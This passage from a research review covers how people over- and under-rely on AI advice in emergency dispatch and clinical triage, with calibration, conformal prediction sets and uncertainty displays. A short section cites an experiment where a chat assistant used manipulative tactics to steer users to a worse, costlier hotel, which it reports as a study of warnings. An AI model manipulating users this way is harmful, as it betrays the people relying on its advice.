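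Getting the advice can also take time. In Shaw and Nave's *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), 485 people worked on puzzles that had a tempting wrong answer. They could consult a chat assistant, which the researchers had set up to give some wrong answers. Among people who opened the chat, a 30-second limit lowered the share who followed a right answer from 80.3% to 67.4%, while the share who followed a wrong one barely changed (74.6% and 72.3%). The difference between those two effects was not statistically significant. Some people may have run out of time before they could enter the assistant's answer, which would lower compliance without making anyone more sceptical.

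Whether advice comes first or second matters, but neither order is clearly better. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which hurried people decided faster, with similar accuracy, when the advice came first. Rieger and Manzey, however, found that advice protected accuracy against time pressure only when it came second.

In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer rejected more of the AI's wrong advice but also more of its right advice. They got no better at telling the two apart, so more time alone wouldn't fix over-reliance and under-reliance. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) tested financial pressure through bonuses, penalties and a bonus with a time limit, and people used advice better under some conditions and worse under others.

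### When most alerts are false

Experiments in baggage screening and other fields have found that people comply less with a system that is often wrong. If most of its alerts are false, they may respond to fewer of them, or finish what they are doing before they look. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and it is partly sensible. In Copenhagen, fewer than one alert in five was right, so the dispatchers had good reason to treat an alert as weak evidence.

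Suppose that 20 of every 100 alerts are true and that nothing on the screen distinguishes them from the false ones. If missing a critical patient is 20 times as bad as a needless response, the dispatcher should respond to every alert, because 20% is above the 5% threshold from the earlier example. If missing a patient is only three times as bad, the threshold is 25%, so she should respond to none of them without further evidence.

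Some people respond to one alert in five because one in five is true. Psychologists call this probability matching, and it is never the best policy here. Given 100 alerts, a responder who did this would find about 4 of the 20 critical patients, miss the other 16 and respond needlessly 16 times.

| Harm per 100 alerts, in needless responses | A miss is 20 times as bad | A miss is 3 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
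| Responds to all | 80 | 80 |
| Responds to 20 at random | 336 | 64 |
| Responds to none | 400 | 60 |

Discounting alerts becomes a harmful habit when it spreads beyond the alerts that justified it. Suppose 30 of the 100 alerts concern breathing and 15 of those are true, while 70 concern falls and only 5 of those are true. A dispatcher who remembers only that the system is "usually wrong" will give a breathing alert far too little weight. She may also keep discounting alerts after the developer has fixed the model, or when the caller has just described the same symptom. If she responds to every alert but does so a minute late, a log that records only whether she complied won't show the problem.

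Runs of bad luck make this worse. If 20% of alerts are true, the chance that ten in a row are false is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so every dispatcher will see such runs. A run is still some evidence that the system has deteriorated. If only 5% of alerts were now true, the chance of ten false alarms in a row would be about 60%. A dispatcher who had thought there was a 10% chance of such a fault should now put it at about 38%. That is enough to justify asking someone to test the software, but not to justify ignoring the eleventh alert.

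False alarms give dispatchers reason to doubt the system's alerts, while misses give them reason to look for problems it hasn't flagged. Since dispatchers hear about false alarms much more often than misses, they may come to distrust the alerts too much and too readily assume that nothing is wrong when there is no alert.

### When following the advice hides its errors

People can also fail to learn from a system's mistakes because the advice determines what they see. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed 105 physicians a series of 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were worthless because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether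 that patient had recovered.

The physicians treated 89.3% of the patients with the "high" label and 55.7% of those with the "low" label. At those rates, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would recover, so the physicians' own choices made the false labels look true. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 51 for the "low" group, close to the correct answer of 50 for both groups, but at 69.5 for the "high" group. They probably overestimated it for the "high" group because they left only about three of those 30 patients untreated, so they had few untreated patients to compare with the treated ones.

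The physicians had no medical details that could have exposed a wrong label, whereas real doctors usually have some. But the same thing could happen in an emergency department if patients whom the software rates as urgent get more tests. Staff would then find more illness among them, and the ratings would seem better than they are.

Clearer feedback can help people reject wrong advice. In another experiment by Shaw and Nave, with 450 people, some participants learned after every puzzle whether they were right and earned money for correct answers. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the other participants, and followed slightly more of its right ones. They also did much better on a puzzle without the assistant, so part of the gain may have come from trying harder. Experimenters can immediately reveal a puzzle's one right answer, but it is hard to tell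 from a patient's recovery whether a particular recommendation was correct.

### What experience protects against

In Dratsch and colleagues' 2023 mammography experiment, described earlier, very experienced readers scored less than three percentage points higher than inexperienced ones when the AI's suggestion was right, but nearly 26 points higher when it was wrong. Experience therefore helps more when the AI is less reliable. At those rates, the very experienced readers would lead by about five points with an AI that is right 90% of the time, and by nearly ten with one that is right 70% of the time.

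Even the very experienced readers made errors in more than half of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats results from simulated reading sessions like this one as signals to follow up rather than demonstrated effects, because radiologists may behave differently when a real patient's diagnosis depends on them.

Most later studies find that experience reduces deference. In the pathology experiment, the reliance score fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under five years to over fifteen. Lower reliance isn't always better, because, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, experienced pathologists may also reject good advice. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer* found the opposite pattern among ten clinicians judging whether patients would need to go to hospital. Those with more years of experience complied more with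 the AI. Ten people are too few to overturn the larger studies, but the result is a reason not to assume that senior staff will catch the AI's errors.

Years of working with an AI may even weaken the skill that helps people catch its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After clinics began using AI routinely, the share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study made a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, they would also become worse at noticing what the AI misses.

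General training in AI has done little so far to improve how clinicians use its advice. The physicians in Pakistan followed errors planted in the AI's advice despite a 20-hour course. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that education about AI did not change clinicians' trust, and that knowing more about AI either had no effect on their decisions or made them worse. Few studies have looked at this, but the result makes sense, because a nurse can know how such models work in general and still not know which of today's recommendations is wrong. Skitka's students did follow fewer wrong instructions after an explanation of that specific error. Willingness to use the software may depend more on the workplace. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* (Jiang, Kong and colleagues,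 2026) found that nurses who felt able to question or override the software without blame viewed it more favourably.

Workload matters more than any other condition in an emergency, but these experiments provide the least evidence about it. Attention declines with fatigue, interruptions and a heavy caseload, and older research linked automation bias mainly to people doing several tasks at once. The experiments set time limits of two to 30 seconds per case, and none varied the number of people waiting. A triage nurse has three to five minutes per case and feels pressure from a full waiting room instead of a countdown.

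| Condition | Expected direction of error | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short deadline, with the advice on the screen from the start | Over-reliance | Moderate: one experiment on assigning vehicles found it, and the pathology results lean the same way |
| Little time to look at the case before the advice arrives | More deference, much of it deserved; under-reliance can remain | Moderate: one experiment on faces, after an earlier version found no significant effect |
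| Little time to weigh advice after reaching one's own answer | Under-reliance | Weak to moderate: one laboratory study |
| Mostly false alerts | Under-reliance, including late responses | Strong in the laboratory for lower compliance; weak for emergency work and for delays |
| Following the advice affects which outcomes people see | Over-reliance | Moderate: physicians with fictitious patients |
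| Little experience of the task | Over-reliance | Moderate: mammography and pathology agree, one very small study does not |
| Long experience of the task | Less over-reliance, perhaps more under-reliance | Moderate for the first part, weak for the second |
| General training in AI | No clear change | Weak: few studies |
| Heavy workload | Probably over-reliance | Weak: little direct evidence from emergency work |

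## How an adviser should convey uncertainty

A nurse or dispatcher with little time can't check every recommendation, so it would help her to know which ones need checking. Many systems attach a single confidence figure for this purpose. But if a dispatcher reads "60% likely to be critical" beside a patient's name, she can't tell why the figure isn't higher, and her next step should depend on the reason.

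### Four reasons for doubt

| Source of doubt | Example | What the dispatcher should do |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the individual case | Of 100 patients with exactly these symptoms, 60 turn out to be critical | Weigh the harm of each error, decide, and have someone call back later |
| Missing data | Nobody asked whether the patient is breathing normally | Ask |
| A situation unlike the training data | The caller is reporting a chemical leak, and the software has learned from no such calls | Set the figure aside and ask an experienced colleague |
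| Doubt whether the proxy measures need | The software predicts abnormal vital signs, but the service wants to reach those whom a fast ambulance would help most | Judge need directly, and tell whoever chose the proxy |

Confusing uncertainty due to chance with uncertainty due to missing data wastes time or hides danger. Further questions won't help if the doubt is pure chance. But a dispatcher who treats missing data as chance will gamble on something she could have found out in five seconds.

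Researchers call the first kind of doubt aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance, and group the next two as epistemic, meaning that they come from a lack of knowledge. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) also lists ontological uncertainty, which concerns how accurately a model represents reality. Doubt about a proxy fits best in this category. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* distinguishes having no evidence from having conflicting evidence. Both can produce an estimate of 50%, but when there is no evidence any new fact helps, whereas when the evidence conflicts the dispatcher needs to find out which of her facts is wrong.

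Software can list unanswered questions and can often flag a call that looks unlike past ones. But it can't detect a bad proxy from its own inputs, so people have to write that warning in advance. The Malawi drought model, for example, couldn't detect from accurate rainfall data that farmers had changed the maize they grew.

### Calibration, overall and by group

To check calibration, an auditor groups past cases by the figure the software gave them and counts how many came true, which should be about 20% of the cases given 20%. Here is an invented example for emergency calls:

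| Software's estimate | Critical, all calls | Critical, city | Critical, countryside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 96 of 1,600 (6%) | 104 of 400 (26%) |
| 20% | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 120 of 800 (15%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| 30% | 150 of 500 (30%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

The software is perfectly calibrated across all calls, but it overstates the risk in the city and badly understates it in the countryside. This matters most when a city patient and a rural patient need the same ambulance. A rural patient with an estimate of 20% is more likely to be critical than a city patient with an estimate of 30%, so a dispatcher who follows the estimates will send the ambulance to the wrong patient.

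*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires stated probabilities to match outcomes within each of many groups as well as overall. This needs far more data. A cardiac arrest score tested in Chiayi, Taiwan, shows how little data a single group can contain. The score predicts whether a patient's heart will start beating again. *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival* reports that this happened for 83.3% of the high-risk group, but that group had only six people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 38.6% to 99.6%.

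When a model is used in a new place, it often still ranks patients correctly by risk, but its probabilities are no longer well calibrated. *Validation of a prediction model for postpartum hospital use* tested a New York City model that predicts hospital visits after childbirth on patients in South Carolina and Florida. The model separated higher-risk from lower-risk patients about as well as before, but systematically overestimated the risk. Adjusting one constant in the formula for each state fixed this. The correction is necessary for anyone who uses a fixed threshold or compares patients from two states, but not for a hospital that only ranks its own patients.

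Treatment makes it harder to check whether software's risk estimates are accurate. Suppose software correctly estimates that certain patients have a 30% chance of dying without an ambulance, and an ambulance halves that chance. If all of them get one, 15% die, and the software appears to have overestimated the risk twofold. Lowering its estimates to match would lead dispatchers to send fewer ambulances to people who need them. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) therefore assesses calibration against what would have happened without the treatment, which an auditor has to estimate.

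Good calibration alone doesn't make a probability useful. If one call in ten is critical, software that rates every call as 10% likely to be critical is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone choose between two patients.

### Conformal prediction

Instead of attaching a percentage to one answer, conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers. The set should contain the right answer a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, explain the common "split" version, which works with any model that gives a probability to each answer. For triage with five urgency levels, it would go like this:

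1. Collect n past patients whose correct level the hospital knows and whom the developers did not use to train the model.
2. Give each patient a score of one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct level. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one ranked ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉, where a is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and a = 0.1, that is 100 × 0.9, so the 90th smallest score.
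4. For a new patient, score all five levels in the same way and keep every level that scores no worse than that cutoff.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85. Then any level with a probability of at least 15% stays in the set. If the model gives a new patient 30% for level 2, 48% for level 3, 17% for level 4 and very little for the others, the nurse sees levels 2, 3 and 4. If it gives the next patient 92% for level 3, she sees only level 3.

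If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 earlier ones, the score of the new patient's correct level is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The set contains the correct level whenever that score falls in the first 90 places, which happens 90% of the time.

More certainty requires larger sets. With an error rate of 1%, the cutoff would be the largest of the 99 scores. An error rate of 0.5% would require the 100th smallest of 99 scores, which doesn't exist, so the set would have to include all five levels. Such a set is always right but gives the nurse no information.

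The guarantee is an average over many patients, but people easily misread it as a statement about the patient in front of them. Hullman and colleagues point out that even some applied research papers make this mistake. If 900 of 1,000 patients speak the nurse's language and their sets contain the right level 95% of the time, the sets for the other 100 could contain it only 45% of the time and the average would still be 90%. A hospital can run the procedure separately for each group, but every group then needs its own labelled cases. Even for the whole population, with only 99 labelled cases the true coverage will typically miss 90% by about three percentage points.

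The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would make no statistical difference. A new disaster can easily break this condition. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) calibrated prediction sets for 95% coverage on clean photographs, then applied them to photographs distorted with blur, snow and frost. Coverage on the distorted images tended to be about 80%. The size of the sets gave some warning, because the median set for difficult images grew from 15 labels to between 41 and 63.

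A damage model calibrated on hurricanes might give no such warning after an earthquake. It may have learned that an intact roof means an intact building, so it may return the single answer "undamaged" for a soft-story building that has lost its ground floor. Because the set would contain only one answer, this error would look like the most certain result on the map.

### Percentages, ranges and colours

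Experiments on these formats often measure how confident people felt or which display they liked, but neither shows whether they made better decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), showing the uncertainty in a forecast lowered users' confidence, but their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task. *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022), an early study of prediction sets, found that people trusted a model more and rated it more useful when they saw sets, but were not significantly more accurate.

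Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, measured decisions. They asked 30 pharmacists to check whether photographs of pills matched the prescribed drug. Half received plain AI advice, and half also saw a chart of the probabilities behind it. Every pharmacist also did 100 checks without AI. These are the shares of correct decisions:

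| Situation (number of cases in 100) | No AI | Plain advice | Advice with chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI rejects it (22) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI approves it (2) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI approves it (60) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI rejects it (16) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All cases | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The chart helped in three of the four situations but did harm in the most common one, so overall accuracy was slightly lower than with plain advice. Lester and colleagues emphasize that the chart protected pharmacists from approving a wrong drug on bad advice. That finding rests on two cases and 15 pharmacists in each group, who made 25 correct rejections with the chart and 23 with plain advice.

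There is stronger evidence that the chart made pharmacists more cautious. Per 100 checks, they accepted about one fewer wrong drug than with plain advice and rejected about two more right ones. That is worthwhile if dispensing a wrong drug is more than twice as bad as a needless second check. But 24% of the drugs in the experiment were wrong. If only 1.5% were wrong, which is the paper's figure for dispensing errors, and the AI's advice was always right, the same pharmacists would reject nearly 80 more right drugs for each additional wrong one they caught. That may still be worthwhile, because a second look at some pills takes seconds. If being cautious means sending more ambulances, a service would need a display that raises doubt more selectively.

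Fygenson and colleagues ran three experiments with 923 people to test how doubt about a forecast as a whole affects decisions. Participants played a game in which they saw a chart of predicted wind speed, with a shaded range, and decided whether to cut the power to prevent a wildfire. Some charts also carried a label giving the forecasters' confidence. The game's payments made cutting the power worthwhile if the chance of dangerous wind exceeded 35%.

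A "low confidence" label made people more likely to cut the power when the chance was 25%, and less likely to when it was 50% or 75%. On both sides of the threshold, this moved them toward the choice that paid less, because payments depended on the range and not the label. In real life the shift could be sensible, if a low-confidence 25% might just as well be 45%. But an adviser can't count on "low confidence" to make people careful, because it also made them less willing to act on large risks.

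Colour, blur and transparency generally influenced decisions about as much as the written label did. But participants strongly associated red, yellow and green with danger, so a red mark that means "the software is sure", like the one in the Swedish dispatch software, is easy to misread.

Fygenson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people acted more cautiously when a forecast came with a 95% range than with a 50% range, because they tended to look at whether the shaded range crossed the danger line. A wider range makes the same forecast look riskier, so the choice of range affects how cautious people are. UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a registered trial, compares 95% ranges with single estimates when the AI is accurate and when it is misleading.

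Frequencies, such as "12 of 100 similar patients", are easy to explain and to check against a log. Fygenson and colleagues list as effective a related format in which the reader counts dots that each stand for an equal share of the probability. No recent randomized study seems to have compared frequencies with percentages for AI advice in emergencies.

A precise number is also a form of advice, and it can mislead. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents read breast images alongside risk estimates from a language model. They chose the right next step in 84.0% of readings when the estimate fitted the case and in 67.3% when the experimenters had made it wrong.

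### When sets help

Zhang and colleagues compared sets with other formats in an experiment with about 600 people, who sorted images into 1,000 categories. The results for difficult, distorted images were:

| What people saw | Accuracy, smaller sets (about 30 answers) | Accuracy, larger sets (about 91 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| The model's top answer, with a percentage | 16.9% | 40.9% |
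| Its top ten answers, with percentages | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| A conformal set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

The two columns cover different images, so formats can only be compared within a column. People did better with sets than with the other kinds of advice in both columns, but in the second they did just as well with no advice. In both columns they did worse with the single answer than with no advice, because the model's top answer for these images was almost always wrong. On easy distorted images, people were more accurate with the single answer (89.6%) than with the set (79.5%), probably because the set made them read alternatives they didn't need.

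Other experiments support short sets. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) found that people were more accurate with smaller sets, except when the images were very easy. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) found that people were more accurate with sets that grew with the model's uncertainty than with fixed-size sets that contained the right answer equally often. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found that sets for cell samples can reliably contain the right answer and still include implausible ones.

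For a choice between two patients, the only useful sets are "A", "B" and "A or B". The last means the software can't choose between them. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* suggests treating a two-answer result as a reason to test again, which would suit a dispatcher who still has time to ask another question.

### Hedging by language models

The words a language model uses to express doubt may not match its actual chance of being right. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites research showing that phrases such as "probably" often don't reflect the model's internal confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which models stated an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. It also reports a 2025 finding, more relevant to emergencies, that models were less likely to explain probabilities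 when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. Newer models may do better, but a service should test them on its own calls before relying on their wording.

Earlier experiments on phrasing gave mixed results. In one, "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." had a smaller effect. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes another in which people accepted fewer answers when the model hedged but were no more accurate. A model that hedges on everything can only make people trust all of its answers less.

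Giving more detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and the other three saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word. Accuracy ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% across the four groups, and the differences were not significant.

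The uncertainty displays changed how people used the answers. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%, with nearly the same increase for right and wrong answers. Marking uncertainty at each step of the reasoning made people check less. They opened the linked sources for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group that saw no uncertainty. The diagram may have looked so careful that people felt the answer had already been checked. The uncertainty scores came from the model and were often overconfident, so more accurate scores might have helped more.

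### Why an accurate signal may change nothing

The Swedish dispatchers may have ignored their confidence marker partly because it had only two levels. Suppose a dispatcher is right 60% of the time on her own. The software marks a group of cases "low confidence", and its advice is right 80% of the time in half of them and 50% of the time in the other half. That averages 65%, so she does better following all of the advice than none of it. If the display separated the two halves, she could follow the advice in the more accurate half and use her own judgment in the other, and be right 70% of the time.

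Showing the AI's uncertainty also can't help much if the person and the AI do badly on the same cases. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* gives this as the reason confidence scores did not improve decisions in one earlier experiment. Low scores correctly showed people where the AI was weak, but the people were weak there too. They needed more information about the case or someone better placed to judge it.

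People may also not know how often an AI is right at a given level of confidence, but they can learn this from experience. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to guess from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right, and told them the truth after each of 50 guesses. Their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten when the AI was overconfident, and from 62% to 88% when it was underconfident. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of people never learned to interpret it. Dispatchers seldom get such feedback, but a service could partly make up for this by printing the AI's record beside its stated confidence, for example "right in 78 of the last 100 cases marked like this".

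Even that may not be enough. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but their accuracy after seeing its answers was only 49.8%. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither people's confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to its answer, while the quality of its explanation made a substantial difference.

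Some researchers would adjust the displayed probability to offset readers' biases. People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, and *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that decisions improved when a calibrated model's figures were adjusted for this. The adjustment causes problems in emergency work. Once a displayed 70% no longer means 70%, nobody can apply a threshold to it or check it against outcomes, and a dispatcher who has learned to correct for her own bias will correct a figure that has already been adjusted. It seems safer to leave the figure alone and change what the display prompts people to do.

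Many displays show a percentage without linking it to an action, so a dispatcher who sees "65%" has the same instructions as one who sees "85%". *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* shows how to provide that link for software that predicts whether an infection will resist a drug. When the result is uncertain, the clinic orders a laboratory test or refers the case to a specialist, and if waiting could kill the patient, it starts treatment with a drug that works against many bacteria.

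### A display for one ambulance and two patients

In the opening example, the model gives patient A, the man with chest pain, a 52% chance of being more urgent than patient B, who fell from a ladder. Instead of listing A first in red, the screen might read:

| On the screen | Doubt it deals with |
|---|---|
| Too close to rank: A was more urgent in 52 of 100 similar pairs | Chance |
| Not recorded for B: is she drowsy or confused? | Missing data |
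| Few similar calls on record (this line appears only when true) | Unfamiliar situation |
| This ranking predicts abnormal vital signs, not who gains most from a fast ambulance | Proxy |
| Ask B's caller now. If there is no answer in 30 seconds, use your own judgment | Action |

The second line is more useful than the first. Suppose callers report drowsiness for 40% of patients like B who are the more urgent of the pair, and for 10% of those who are not. If the husband reports it, the chance that B is the more urgent rises from 48% to 79%. If he says she is alert, it falls to 38%. A dispatcher who asks and then picks the likelier patient will be right in 66 pairs out of 100, compared with 52 without asking, however the 52% is displayed.

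The screen should show less text in a clear case. "Send to A first: right in 90 of 100 similar pairs" is enough if nothing important is missing. The line about the proxy could move to training and a help page once dispatchers know it. Colour should mark only danger to the patient. Nobody has tested this display, but a dispatch centre could show it in half of its cases, chosen at random, and compare which patients got the ambulance with and without it.

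### A damage map that shows where nobody has looked

Damage maps commonly colour undamaged buildings green, as in the example in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). That is too reassuring. The drone exercise in *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) kept "un-classified" buildings in blue, apart from "no damage" in green. A map for search coordinators could go further and give each category its own next step:

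| Category | Appearance | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Damage seen | Solid dark colour | Send a team, or a drone first if false alarms are common |
| No damage seen from above | Pale neutral colour | Lower priority, with some spot checks |
| Observed but unclear | Dotted | Get a second image or ask someone nearby |
| Not observed | Hatched, with the reason (cloud, no image, outside the area) | Send a drone or phone the district |

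Take three invented districts with 1,000 buildings each:

| District | Damage seen | No damage seen | Not observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 60 | 940 | 0 |
| North | 30 | 270 | 700 |
| Harbour | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

A map coloured by the number of damaged buildings would rank East first and leave Harbour blank. But 10% of the observed buildings in North show damage, compared with 6% in East. If the rest of North is similar, it has about 100 damaged buildings. The images show only that the number is between 30 and 730, assuming the 30 detected are damaged and the model missed none in the part it observed. They provide no information about Harbour. A coordinator with one team and one drone could reasonably send the team to East, where she knows of damage, and the drone to Harbour.

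The "no damage seen" column needs a figure too. If the model catches 80% of damaged buildings and all 60 of its flags in East are right, another 15 damaged buildings are among the 940. The model will miss more damage in coarser images. Dietrich and colleagues found that free satellite images with 10-metre pixels could reveal building damage in many disasters, but scattered damage was harder to detect and locating the buildings was the weakest step.

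Guessing the damage in the hatched areas from neighbouring areas is risky, because whatever hid them may be connected to the damage, as when smoke covers burning streets. The map should also give the time of each image, since a strong aftershock can make every "no damage seen" label out of date within a minute.

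## How an adviser should disagree, and which cases it should leave to people

If a dispatcher sees the software's ranking before she has read the calls, she may never form a view of her own. If she picks a patient first, she and a later auditor can see where her choice differs from the ranking, but she may have lost scarce seconds on a decision she could have made at once with the ranking in front of her.

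### Which answer should come first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared consulting an AI before and after making a diagnosis. Seventy US physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to collaborate. One group saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. The other group wrote down their answers, pasted them into the AI along with the case, and could then revise them. In both groups, the AI could also list its points of agreement and disagreement with the physician.

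Physicians scored 85% when the AI answered before them and 82% when it answered after them. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's answers. The three-point gap could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026). It also took about a minute less per case, out of roughly eleven minutes, though that could be due to chance too.

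The AI alone scored 87%, so any arrangement that made physicians follow it more would probably have raised their scores. With a weaker adviser, the other order might work better.

Going second also changed the AI's answers. It was instructed to analyse the case independently, but in a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% of the time when it had not. A physician who wanted a second opinion therefore often did not get an independent one. The remedy is to have the software answer before it receives the physician's diagnoses and hide its answer until she has committed to hers, but the trial did not test this.

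Other research on timing mostly favours early advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which suggestions improved diagnosis if they came before physicians had formed a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when they and the AI worked in sequence.

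Physicians seem to prefer to reach their own judgment before looking at an AI's advice. Nine of the ten interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) said they would look at the AI's recommendation last, as a final check. That habit protects right answers, but physicians miss some good advice. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians with AI rarely abandoned a correct answer. They listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for clinicians without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. Their improvement was only about half of what they could have achieved by copying the model.

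Having people commit to a choice before they see the AI's advice also shows whether they deferred to it or reached the same choice on their own, which accuracy scores don't measure. A dispatch centre could get much of that information by asking for a first choice in a random tenth of cases, which would add a tenth as much time as asking in every case.

### Forced checks

Committing first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision to make the person think. Medicine and aviation used such steps, including checklists and diagnostic time-outs, long before AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals and had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it. Some participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some waited 30 seconds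 for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times in four.

| Finding the right ingredient | No AI | AI with ordinary explanations | AI with a forced check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The forced checks reduced over-reliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. Those averages imply that when the AI was right, people did slightly worse with a forced check, at about 67% compared with 72% without one. That loss may be due to chance, but if it is real, a forced check raises overall accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. This suggests using forced checks where the AI's record is poor instead of on every case.

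The three checks did about equally well, so a dispatch centre has no reason to choose the 30-second wait. People found the system more complex with forced checks, and those who liked and trusted it more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a check works. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate the extra effort better than consumers, who typically abandon systems that demand it.

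Newer tests are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 150 people made choices with a chat assistant that used manipulative tactics, for example to steer them to a worse and more expensive hotel. Without a warning, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A well-timed warning that they could dismiss lowered this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups. The experiment therefore doesn't show that requiring a reply helped or did harm.

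*AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which forced checks failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice. *Who Does What?* cites evidence that such checks can make automation bias worse. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a simulation without AI in which physicians thought a debiasing exercise had helped them, but their diagnoses were no more accurate.

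A forced check takes effort but gives people no new information. A dispatcher who has to type a reason for accepting the ranking still doesn't know whether the woman who fell from the ladder is drowsy.

### Four ways to voice disagreement

Suppose the dispatcher has chosen patient A and the software ranks patient B higher. The software's simplest response is a bare alert, such as "Check this choice". It takes a second to read, and the hotel experiment shows that a short warning can change decisions. But, like the Copenhagen alerts, a bare alert gives the dispatcher nothing to verify.

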